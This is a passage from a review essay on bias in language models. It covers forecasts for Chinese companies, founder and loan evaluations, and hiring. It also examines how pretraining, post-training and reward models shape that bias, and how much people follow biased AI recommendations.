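The gap was smaller for Chinese companies with a US listing, which get more coverage in English. This fits the explanation, but the reported margins of error are implausibly narrow. That can happen when an estimate depends on very few companies or industries, and the paper does not report how many companies had a US listing.

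In the most direct test, Cao and colleagues gave both models summaries of all the Chinese articles about each company, and the gap disappeared. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 RMB, while DeepSeek's average changed by only 0.002 RMB. They conclude that the summaries contained information that DeepSeek already had but ChatGPT lacked.

The results have other possible explanations. Even a model that had already learned the news would probably revise some forecasts after reading the articles, so DeepSeek may have largely ignored them. The added news was negative on balance, so it might have lowered ChatGPT's forecasts regardless of why they were too high. The paper's explanation would be more convincing if ChatGPT had also raised its forecasts for companies with mostly good news, but the paper does not report whether it did.

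The results for tone are less reliable than those for prices and earnings. In one analysis, no difference remained between the models' descriptions after the news was added, but another implies that ChatGPT's became much more negative than DeepSeek's.

The forecasts for 100 invented companies were a test of whether a Chinese name alone made ChatGPT optimistic. The two models gave similar forecasts, and the margin of error for prices was small enough to rule out a gap as large as the one for real companies. Zhang finds it puzzling that models can make forecasts for companies that do not exist, and asks whether this means that the forecasts don't depend on information about the company. But the forecasts would be similar if both models fell back on a typical Chinese share price when they had no other information, and would differ only when one of them had information about the company.

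Zhang also asks how invented companies can have financial data. The analysis adjusted for their size, debt and profits, but the paper does not explain where those numbers came from.

Writing the prompt in Mandarin reduced the gap in both forecasts by more than a third, and online search reduced it by about three quarters. The effect of search fits the idea that ChatGPT was missing information. Zhang suggests that the gap may also arise because ChatGPT has had less contact with Chinese users and so less chance to adjust to them. The tests don't completely rule this out, but the lack of a gap for invented companies makes a general tendency toward optimism about China less likely.

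### Why missing news can also cause pessimism

Foreign bias should depend on which kind of news is missing. A model trained mostly on English text will overrate a company if only Chinese outlets report a fire at its factory, and underrate it if only Chinese outlets report a major new contract. Chinese coverage was negative on balance during this period, so ChatGPT's assessments were too optimistic on average.

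The data partly support this. ChatGPT's price forecasts were 4.4 RMB higher than DeepSeek's when positive news was equally common in the two countries, but about 0.7 RMB lower when all the positive news was in Chinese outlets. The paper does not report whether the 0.7 RMB difference is statistically significant.

The gap in earnings forecasts shrank from 0.47 to 0.30 RMB but did not reverse, although the paper's introduction says that ChatGPT became pessimistic about both earnings and prices. There is good evidence that missing positive news made ChatGPT less optimistic, but only the price forecasts suggest that it became pessimistic.

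An investor usually cannot tell which news a model has missed, so lowering every forecast for a foreign company would not correct the bias. Cao and colleagues recommend adding local news to the prompt and comparing several models.

They also looked for signs that the bias had spread to human analysts. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, US analysts became more optimistic about Chinese companies than analysts in China did, by 0.4% of the share price. The change was larger for companies whose negative news was mostly in Chinese outlets. The same comparison for US companies gave 0.26%, which is not much smaller than 0.4%, though it was not statistically significant. The researchers did not know which analysts used ChatGPT, and the version available in 2022 was much older than the one they tested. They call the evidence only suggestive.

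### How both studies can be right

Lower ratings for Global South companies and overly optimistic forecasts for Chinese ones are compatible findings because the two studies made different comparisons. Elbouanani and colleagues compared the same model's ratings of different companies, while Cao and colleagues compared two models' forecasts for the same company. For example, if ChatGPT rated an American company 70 and a Chinese one 60, and DeepSeek rated them 70 and 50, ChatGPT's rating of the Chinese company would be lower than its rating of the American one but higher than DeepSeek's rating of the Chinese one.

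Zhang suggests connecting the two by checking whether the same model is more optimistic about Chinese companies than about American ones. This comparison would also be closer to how economists usually study home bias, investors' tendency to prefer companies from their own country.

The companies and models also differed. China is only one part of the Global South, and the clearest regional penalties in the entity swap were in Africa, South America and Oceania. That test did not include ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

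Thin coverage in the training data could also produce both results. If the data contains little about a company, it contains less praise of its products but also fewer reports of its scandals. This would fit the results for African companies, which got low ratings for quality but few suspected violations, and for the Chinese companies whose bad news ChatGPT seems to have missed. Nobody has tested this explanation on the same companies in both kinds of task.

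### Founders and business proposals

There is very little evidence on founders. The main study is *Detecting gender stereotype biases against women entrepreneurs in large language models*, by Li Hongfei of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) and three colleagues. CUHK Business School's *Does AI perpetuate the boy's club in startups?* describes the study's experiments but gives no sample sizes, effect sizes or version of ChatGPT, so it shows the direction of the results but not their strength.

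ChatGPT showed little sign of gender stereotyping in the simpler tasks. Li and colleagues first asked it to describe successful entrepreneurs using a list of eight traits, such as dominance, aggressiveness and warmth. It chose assertive, expressive and warm for both men and women.

In another experiment, ChatGPT read a text that emphasised masculine traits, feminine traits, both or neither, and then evaluated a proposal from a founder whose gender was not clear. It did not rate the proposal lower after reading about feminine traits. It rated real business ideas from Reddit higher when they were written in a warmer, more collaborative style.

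ChatGPT instead favoured assertive pitches that embraced risk when it had to act as a venture capitalist and calculate an investment score from personality traits and detailed business ideas. Li suggests that ChatGPT treated the task as a mathematical exercise and did not recognise that gender was involved.

That explanation is plausible, but the role and the type of task changed together. ChatGPT may have favoured assertive pitches because it was imitating a venture capitalist, whether or not it was asked for a formula. Asking for a formula without mentioning venture capital would help separate the two effects.

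The experiments also mostly tested traits that people associate with men or women, rather than the founder's gender. As with the gender-coded wording in the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, a preference for assertive pitches would disadvantage women only if they wrote less assertively on average, and the article gives no evidence that they do. An experiment that keeps the pitch the same and changes only the founder's name is missing.

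### Choosing between people from richer and poorer countries

A founder's country could matter as well as their gender. The closest evidence is from an academic setting. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives requests for an article, a dataset or a CV. The models approved every request when they considered them one at a time. The researchers then made them choose between two people, one from the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and one from the Global South, who differed only in nationality. They tested 2,560 pairs of countries, presenting each pair in both orders.

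| Model | Chose the person from the Global South | Estimated share if both countries had the same income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

The three large models mostly favoured people from poorer countries, whichever region they came from. They often chose someone from Ethiopia or Rwanda but rarely someone from Qatar, which the study counts as Global South. The two small models favoured the Global North even after the researchers adjusted for income. Claude declined to choose in 3.3% of cases, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality alone would be discrimination.

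These results don't necessarily conflict with the preference for Western companies in the entity swap, because the questions were different. Someone in a poor country may need a free article more, so national income is a reasonable way to break a tie. The same reasoning could affect a model that awards small grants to entrepreneurs. It would be less relevant when a model predicts which start-up will make money, and a poor home country could then count against the founder.

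Model size doesn't explain the difference in any simple way. In the entity swap, larger open-weight models were more biased than smaller ones, whereas the large models here favoured poorer countries. AlDahoul and colleagues note that their large and small models also differed in training data and post-training, so their experiment cannot identify the cause.

### Evidence from personal loans

Brief searches found no experiment that directly tests whether a founder's name or country affects start-up screening or small-business loans. Some experiments cover other kinds of credit, and their results conflict.

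Two tests of loan approval found little or no penalty for Black or female applicants. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a model approved 27.27% of applications with typically White names and 27.13% of otherwise identical ones with typically Black names. Only 22 of the 1,500 pairs got different decisions. When Arcuschin and colleagues applied their method to loan approvals, five models favoured women and two favoured minority applicants. Some models' decisions also varied with the applicant's language proficiency or the application's formality, which could matter for founders writing in a second language.

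*MASCA* (2025) reports bias against women in a credit system made up of several models, but the test was small. Changing the applicant from male to female altered 14 of 115 decisions and reduced accuracy from 65% to 58%. These figures imply that 11 correct decisions became wrong and three wrong ones became correct, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Accuracy fell further, to 51%, when the researchers removed gender, so the system may simply have been unstable.

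The largest gaps appeared when the neighbourhood changed instead of the name. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) placed each of 8,373 applications from US mortgage records in both a mostly White neighbourhood and a mostly minority one, with the same finances. Three of the four models rejected significantly more applications from the minority neighbourhood, by up to 20.6 percentage points. Real lenders had denied these applications, so many were probably weak or borderline, and the gap might be smaller among typical applicants.

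A small-business lender usually knows where the business operates, so removing the owner's name would not prevent this kind of bias. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably reduce the gap and sometimes widened it. It also widened the gap in how often the models gave "Other" as the reason for a rejection, a reason that leaves an applicant little to challenge.

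## Evidence on where the bias comes from

A model's bias could come from pretraining text that portrays groups differently, from pretraining text that contains little about some people and places, or from post-training. The source affects which fixes work. For example, adding local news to a prompt can help a model that lacks information about a company, but it won't stop a model from associating senior jobs with men.

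Much of the evidence is indirect, because few developers release their training data and retraining a large model is expensive. The effects of post-training are easier to study than those of pretraining text, since several developers publish versions of their open-weight models from before and after post-training.

### How uneven text becomes an uneven answer

Suppose 60% of senior engineers are men, but journalists quote the men more often. The training text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The senior engineer said that", and the next word is "he" in 700 of them and "she" in 300. During pretraining, the model gets a larger penalty the less probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If *p* is the probability it gives to "he" and 1 − *p* the probability of "she", the average penalty is:

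penalty = −0.7 × ln(*p*) − 0.3 × ln(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *p* is 0.7, so training pushes the model towards 70%. At a temperature of zero, the model writes "he" every time. A group that is 60% male is then 70% male in the text and 100% male in the output.

The same association can affect how a model judges applicants. If "he" and "she" are equally common in the text overall, "senior engineer" is about 2.3 times (700/300) as likely to appear with "he" as with "she". A man's name could therefore make an applicant seem a slightly better match for the job. Years of relevant experience are much stronger evidence than a name, so the name should usually have little effect on how the model judges a detailed résumé.

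Missing text causes a different problem. A model that has seen little about a company has to rely on what is typical of similar companies. A simple formula from statistics shows the effect:

estimate = (*n* × company's average + *k* × general average) / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of reports about the company, and *k* sets how much weight the general average gets. Suppose reports about companies in general have an average tone of +10, reports about one troubled manufacturer average −30, and *k* is 10. With 90 reports, the estimate is −26. With only two, it is about +3, so the manufacturer looks healthy. A system trained to make good predictions from limited evidence will tend to behave similarly, although a language model doesn't calculate this formula.

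### Age and gender in online images and text

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025) is the most detailed study of unequal portrayal. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men on all five, whether people or software judged the ages. Among celebrities whose real ages were known, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 3.3 on Wikipedia and 5.4 in Google Images.

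US census data show no clear age difference between men and women in the workforce since 2009. In sales, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but Google Images showed the men as older. The comparison covers whole industries because the census data did not give age by gender for each occupation. The age gap in images was larger for occupations with higher status and pay, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.1.

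To study text, the researchers measured associations inside nine language models. GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, associated categories such as "chairman of the board" more with men and older people, and "intern" and "secretary" more with women and younger people. Across 3,495 categories, the correlation between maleness and age was 0.87. In the census, an occupation's share of women had no correlation with its median age. The comparison isn't exact, because many of the 3,495 categories are not census occupations. The measurements also show what the models learned from the text, which may differ from what a direct count would find.

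Guilbeault and colleagues then had ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o mini in June 2024, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The résumés for women described applicants who were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

When ChatGPT scored the résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men more. Each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men. ChatGPT had written the résumés itself, so those of older men may also have been better in other ways, and the scores don't show that it would rate identical résumés differently. The invented work histories are stronger evidence because only the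 name in the request changed.

These assumptions could help explain why models suggest lower salaries for women when a request gives few details about experience. But the researchers did not change ChatGPT's training text or compare the model before and after post-training, so the link between online text and these résumés is an inference.

They also tested whether online images affect people's beliefs about age. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants who searched for an image of an occupation and uploaded one of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation to be 5.5 years lower than did those who uploaded one of a man. Compared with a control group, however, estimates were 1.8 years lower after an image of a woman and 0.6 years higher after one of a man, which implies a gap of only about 2.4 years. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. Participants also chose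 which image to upload, so people who already pictured an occupation as young and female may have picked a woman.

### Rare names and missing information

A model can be at a disadvantage with names that are rare in its training text, even before it has learned anything about the people who have them. The software that divides text into tokens usually keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. "Emily" might be a single token, for example, while "Lakisha" becomes two or three fragments that also occur in unrelated words. The model then learns "Emily" as a unit from many contexts but has to build up "Lakisha" from its parts.

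In American data, a name's rarity, its token count and the race it signals tend to be correlated, so swapping names can't separate their effects. The embedding models Wilson and Caliskan tested no longer preferred White names when the names were equally rare, which suggests that frequency matters. But they changed the names and not the training text, so they didn't directly test whether a name's frequency in training causes the bias.

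The evidence on restaurants and Chinese companies is similarly limited. It fits the idea that models lack information about some places, but it doesn't show what would happen if the pretraining text covered those places better.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, by Ze Wang, Guobin Shen and Michael Thaler, examined how models evaluate incomplete résumés. Résumés for candidates with no work experience had no employment section, so the model also had no information about their general skills. Among these candidates, post-training added a penalty of about 5% to 7% in the odds of selection for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates. The models seemed to make less favorable inferences about these groups when information was missing, as employers do in some forms of statistical discrimination.

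This penalty appeared after post-training, so pretraining text alone can't explain it. But before post-training, the models barely responded to anything on the résumé, so similar expectations could have been present without affecting their choices.

### The same models before and after post-training

Gao and colleagues propose that post-training reversed an earlier preference for White applicants. The dates are consistent with this, but newer models also differ from older ones in their pretraining text, size and design. Comparing the same model before and after post-training removes most of these differences.

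Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten matched pairs of models on 177 occupations. Each model chose between two candidates with different qualifications, and the résumés stated gender, race and disability explicitly. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten model families on 76 occupations. They used names to signal race and gender and a graduation date to signal age, and measured how much each detail changed a candidate's chance of being chosen over a fixed competitor.

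No preference appears as 50% in the first two results columns and as zero in the last two. The percentages and the "after" figures are calculated from the published estimates.

| Group | Chance of beating an equal candidate, before (Wang, Shen and Thaler) | After | Change in chance of selection, before (Bone and colleagues) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 50.6% | 53.2% | +2.0 points | +3.1 points |
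| Black, compared with White | 50.5% | 52.4% | −0.3 points | +1.2 points |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | – | – |
| Older, compared with younger | – | – | −2.1 points | −5.7 points |

On average, post-training strengthened an existing preference for women in the ten models that Bone and colleagues tested. None of the models significantly favoured men before post-training. One model, Nemotron Nano 3, accounts for more than half of the average increase. Without it, the increase falls from 1.1 points to 0.5 but remains statistically significant.

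For race, the average shift comes from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, and is close to zero without them. Before post-training, Gemma 3 favoured White names by 7.1 points and Granite 4 by 6.5. Afterwards, Gemma 3 showed almost no gap and Granite 4 favoured Black names by 1.0 point. Granite 4 therefore fits the proposed reversal, but its choices before post-training had almost no relation to the candidates' qualifications, so its preference for White names may be weak evidence of how it would have judged applicants if it had weighed their qualifications.

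Wang, Shen and Thaler report that post-training amplified the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%. These percentages are large partly because the models chose almost at random beforehand. Post-training also increased the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the advantage for women grew by only about 10% to 50%, and the penalty for disabled candidates shrank. Post-training may therefore have mainly made the models' choices less random, which made their existing preferences visible. The full gap still affects applicants in either case.

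The stages of post-training can have different effects. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then train it on preferences or rewards. The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its Olmo models from each stage, so Bone and colleagues could test the effect of each one separately. Before post-training, Olmo 3 favoured Black names by 2.0 points. This preference disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, while the penalty for older applicants rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points. The later stages changed little.

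However, Wang, Shen and Thaler found that post-training strengthened a closely related Olmo model's internal bias towards choosing a candidate described as Black. The two results may differ because one study used names and the other stated the candidate's race. A model could learn to react to the word "Black" in a demographic section without reacting the same way to a name.

The penalty for older applicants grew in eight of the ten families, the most consistent change in the study. ChatGPT's higher scores for older applicants do not necessarily contradict this, because the older applicants it invented also tended to have more experience. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, applicants with earlier graduation dates had no additional experience.

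Post-training also made the models agree more often. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, but the share was higher for older applicants (20.1%) than for younger ones (14.5%). An applicant rejected by one of these models would therefore have been more likely to be rejected by the others.

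Other studies also suggest that post-training often leaves the direction of a bias unchanged. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how much expertise models showed when answering as people from different groups. Instruction tuning generally raised the expertise scores but left the groups in much the same order. In the test of company names, tuning reduced bias without reversing it. Bone and colleagues cite work by Itzhak and colleagues on cognitive biases, which are errors in judgement that people also make. That work found that pretraining mattered most and instruction tuning had a smaller effect.

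None of these comparisons included GPT-3.5 before post-training. Post-training may have reversed a preference for White or male applicants in some older models, but the evidence does not support this as a general account of how models changed.

### Group preferences in reward models

Post-training often uses a reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is:

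P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

When a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that people would prefer the higher-scored answer. If the people whose choices trained the reward model favoured one group, it can learn to do the same. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) argues that this unfairness could then pass to the finished language model, but does not demonstrate that it does.

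In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested reward models by adding a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of identical answers. They trained the models on Reddit posts, treating comments with more upvotes as better. One model, based on Llama 2 and trained on legal advice, scored the answer with "I am a woman" higher than the one with "I am a man" in about 90% of comparisons. It scored "I am black" higher than "I am white" in about 79%.

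The preferences came mainly from the Reddit data. Before this training, the underlying language models had different preferences, but afterwards they all tended to favour the sentences about women and Black people. Reward models trained on a dataset from Anthropic instead preferred "I am white" to "I am black". Preference data can therefore bias a reward model in either direction, and post-training may favour different groups at different companies.

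Kumar and colleagues also showed that changing the data could reduce the bias. They added three copies of each example with randomly chosen identity sentences, so that the sentences no longer helped predict which answer people preferred. The reward models' preference between men and women fell to nearly zero, with little loss of accuracy. However, they did not use these reward models to train a language model, and real answers rarely begin by stating the writer's race or gender.

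Pretraining can still influence a reward model after it has learned from preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma. The Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference appeared even when the preference data and training method were the same, and it was already present in the pretrained models.

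These findings are compatible with the Reddit results, because a reward model could learn its response to "I am a woman" from preference data and still score achievement words higher because of its pretraining. This tendency might matter in hiring, where male-coded wording raised salary estimates, but Christian and colleagues did not test applicants or demographic groups.

Reward models can also penalise African American English, as *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found. This could help explain why language models treat Black names favourably but still mark down the dialect.

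### What happened when researchers changed the training

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that most directly links a reward model to a finished language model, in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on 10,000 conversations that did not mention people, so that it started with little demographic bias. They then trained it with a reward model on pairs of requests that differed only in race or gender, such as a Black user and a White user asking for cooking instructions.

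The answers became more helpful, but the gaps between groups widened. Ordinary reward training left the largest gap on the yes-or-no scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues. It also got the lowest ratings for treating both groups alike in substance, tone and assumed ability, and for avoiding irrelevant comments about identity. The same training appeared to reduce bias on a well-known multiple-choice test, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

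The reward model scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher when the user was White or male. This bias did not affect training, because the method only compares answers to the same request. Adding 0.24 points to every answer for a White user does not change how those answers rank.

A smaller effect that did matter was the reward model's preference for answers matched to the user's race. Answers originally written for White users scored 0.33 points higher when paired with the White user's request than with the Black user's. Answers written for Black users also scored higher with the White user's request, but by only 0.15 points. Half of the gap between these two differences, about 0.09 points, is the bonus for matching the user's race. The equivalent bonus for gender was about 0.15 points. Training can therefore teach a model to answer two groups differently even when their race or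 gender is irrelevant.

Demir and colleagues reduced the problem by swapping words such as "he" and "she" in the answers and comparing both groups' answers under the same request. This kept most of the gain in helpfulness and improved the ratings for equal treatment, but the gap on the yes-or-no scenarios still grew. The experiment used one small model and mostly general requests, so commercial models may behave differently when they screen applicants.

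Few of the proposed causes have had a test this direct:

| Proposed cause | What researchers changed | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Text portrays groups unequally | The name in the request | That the training text caused the different answers |
| Text contains little about some names or places | The rarity of the names, or the news in the prompt | That more pretraining text would have the same effect |
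| Post-training changes hiring decisions | The stage of training they tested | Which examples or preferences caused the change |
| Preference data biases reward models | The preference data and the underlying model | That the bias reaches hiring decisions |
| Reward training widens gaps in answers | The training of a small model | That the same happens in large commercial models |

### What developers would have to disclose

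To test the proposed reversal, OpenAI would have to run the same résumés through GPT-3.5 before and after post-training, and do the same for its later models. Outside researchers can't do this because OpenAI never released GPT-3.5's weights. Other developers of closed models could publish the same comparison without releasing their models.

Evidence that a model changed during post-training does not show which data changed it. Olmo 3 is the only family in the study by Wang, Shen and Thaler with fully open training data. Of the safety examples in its post-training data, 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. Examples that argued for equal treatment were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. This might explain why post-training helped women and Black candidates but not disabled ones. Testing that explanation would require retraining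 Olmo with more examples about disability and checking whether the penalty for disabled candidates shrank.

Developers would also need to publish their preference data, or at least their reward models' scores for answers that differ only in a person's identity. *Rejected Dialects* points out that little is known about who labels most of this data. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether a reward model's scores reflect the labellers, their instructions or the answers they chose from.

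Developers could report how often names, places and companies appear in pretraining text, and in what contexts. Those counts would show whether a model's errors and preferences correlate with that coverage, but not whether the coverage caused them. A stronger test would be to train two small models on the same text, except with names or pronouns swapped in half of the relevant passages for one model, and then give both the same job applications.

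## Studies of real applicants and of people who act on a model's advice

We can know where a bias comes from without knowing how much it affects real applicants. Tests on invented résumés do not show how groups fare in a real applicant pool, whether the applicants a model scores highest would do the job well, or what recruiters do with the scores.

Studies have found that general-purpose models can produce unequal results among real applicants even without seeing their names, and that people often follow a biased recommendation. Evidence from recruiters in Denmark is more encouraging.

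### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio compares groups' selection rates. If a model selects 30% of one group and 40% of another, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. This is below 0.8, the US warning threshold under the four-fifths rule in EEOC guidelines. Kaya and Bogers (2026) point out in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that the threshold is only a rule of thumb and may not suit countries outside the US.

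A low ratio does not prove that a model treated anyone differently because of their group. Suppose a model selects 60% of applicants who have a forklift licence and 20% of those who don't, whatever their group. If half of group A and a quarter of group B have a licence, the model selects 40% of group A and 30% of group B. The ratio is 0.75, although group membership made no difference to anyone's chances. The employer might still have to justify using the licence as a criterion.

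A ratio of 1 doesn't rule out unequal treatment either. Suppose the model now penalises group B, selecting only 50% of its members with a licence and 10% of those without. If three quarters of group B have a licence, the model selects 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40% of the group, the same as group A. The ratio is 1, although everyone in group B has a lower chance of selection than a similar applicant in group A.

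Equal overall rates can also hide gaps within the pool of candidates. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment software, describes an audit by Galdón-Clavell of about 497,000 matches between candidates and vacancies at a public employment service. The overall results looked equal, but the audit found disparities by salary, age and combinations of characteristics. The system dates from 2017 to 2022, so the audit is evidence about overall rates as a measure of bias more than about current language models.

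When groups are small, a single selection can change the ratio of selection rates substantially. Selecting three out of ten people from one group and four out of ten from another also gives a ratio of 0.75, but selecting one more person from the first group would raise it to 1.

### A comparison on 10,000 real applications

The most direct comparison of language models on real applications is *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), whose authors all work for Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software. They tested nine general-purpose models and Eightfold's own product, Match Score, on roughly 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, and Match Score performed best.

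Software removed names, locations and contact details from each résumé. Each model then scored how well the candidate fitted the job, and the researchers counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above that model's median score. The researchers knew which candidates had succeeded, defined as getting an on-site interview, an offer or the job. They also had candidates' self-reported gender and race, but did not show these to the models.

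In these selected results, accuracy is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing would give 0.5. The other columns show the impact ratio for the group with the lowest selection rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
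| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

The low ratios for race mainly reflect gaps other than the one between Black and White applicants. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian applicants, 68.5% of White ones, 65.9% of Black ones and 59.3% of Native American ones. Its ratio of 0.774 is the Native American rate divided by the Asian rate, while the Black rate divided by the White rate is 0.96. The margin of error for the 0.774 figure is ±0.071, so the true ratio could be above 0.8. Some other models, such as Llama 3.1-405B with a ratio of 0.667, fall too far below 0.8 for chance to explain easily.

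Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the gaps to bias within the language models, but their data can't establish this. The models saw no names, so they must have responded to something else in the applications, which could be a proxy for race or a real difference in qualifications. Asian applicants may also have applied for different jobs. Because the researchers knew who had succeeded, they could have checked whether equally successful applicants from different groups got similar scores, but their published comparison uses only overall selection rates.

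The cut-off also makes the models hard to compare. Many candidates had exactly the median score, so GPT-4o selected about 68% of applicants and Llama 4 Maverick about 54%. As in the tests with invented résumés, a lenient cut-off can make a model look fairer than it would at an employer that interviews one applicant in ten.

Match Score had other advantages besides being evaluated by the company that made it. Eightfold had trained it on hiring data, whereas the general models received only a prompt. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they decided whom to interview, the ratings would also have influenced the outcomes they were supposed to predict. The paper does not say whether this happened. A specialised model may plausibly do better, but an independent test would be more convincing. The general models in the comparison are also old by now.

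### Whether people correct biased recommendations

Many employers say that a person makes the final decision. A model's bias matters less if that person notices and corrects it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do so, with 528 participants in the United States recruited online.

Participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants for a job. Four applicants, two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, had résumés of similar quality. The fifth lacked the qualifications. Each participant chose once without help and three times with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. In fact, the researchers had set how strongly the recommendations favoured each group. They based the moderate levels of bias on tests of real embedding models.

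These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner:

| Recommendations | How often they favoured White applicants | How often participants chose more White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Completely biased towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
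| Completely biased against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

People given moderately biased advice reproduced the bias almost exactly. When the advice was completely biased, they followed it a little less closely, but still favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs and 85% for poorly paid ones. They followed the advice whether it favoured White applicants or the other group, so they were not simply using it as an excuse to choose White applicants.

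Participants chose three of the four qualified applicants, so they always took two from one group and one from the other. If 90% of choices include two White applicants, participants choose each White applicant about 95% of the time and each of the others about 55%, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.58. Without recommendations, the ratio was about 0.99.

Following the advice was also easy to justify in this experiment, because the qualified applicants were about equally good and a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie. People might resist more if the advice favoured a clearly weaker applicant. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and participants chose the unqualified applicant in 15% of the original trials. Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials, along with others affected by an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526 trials.

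### What reduced the effect

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing applicants. This sorting exercise, which some employers use in training on unconscious bias, measures how quickly someone links racial groups with ideas such as high status. Taking the test first shifted choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13%. For example, it made participants more likely to choose Black and Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs.

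This is weak evidence that the test protects people from biased advice. None of the comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant, and the overall effect was on which race people chose for which kind of job, not on how closely they followed the recommendations. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices.

Participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant resisted them only in some cases. Their choices changed by 4% on average when the recommendations completely favoured the group that stereotypes would suggest, but by 49% when they completely favoured the other group. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson says that people accepted the AI's bias unless it was obvious. People may find it easier to resist a stereotype they recognise than a preference they have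 never thought about.

### Tests with professionals and real recruiters

Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants in twelve pairs. Some got recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Others got them from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest decided without AI advice.

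The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Those participants followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI's. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people could override it to suit their own preferences. Italian and German participants each preferred applicants of their own nationality.

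These professionals' pay depended on how well their chosen applicant performed a task, so they had a reason to follow a discriminatory AI if they thought it was accurate. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The AI was an older type of statistical model, but participants saw its recommendation in much the same form as they would see a language model's. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

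Kaya and Bogers found a better result at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Software there recommends 100 candidates for each vacancy, and a recruiter can use the list or skip it before searching a database of CVs. The database hides names, photos and gender. The researchers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 and compared how often women and men in the database were selected:

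| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
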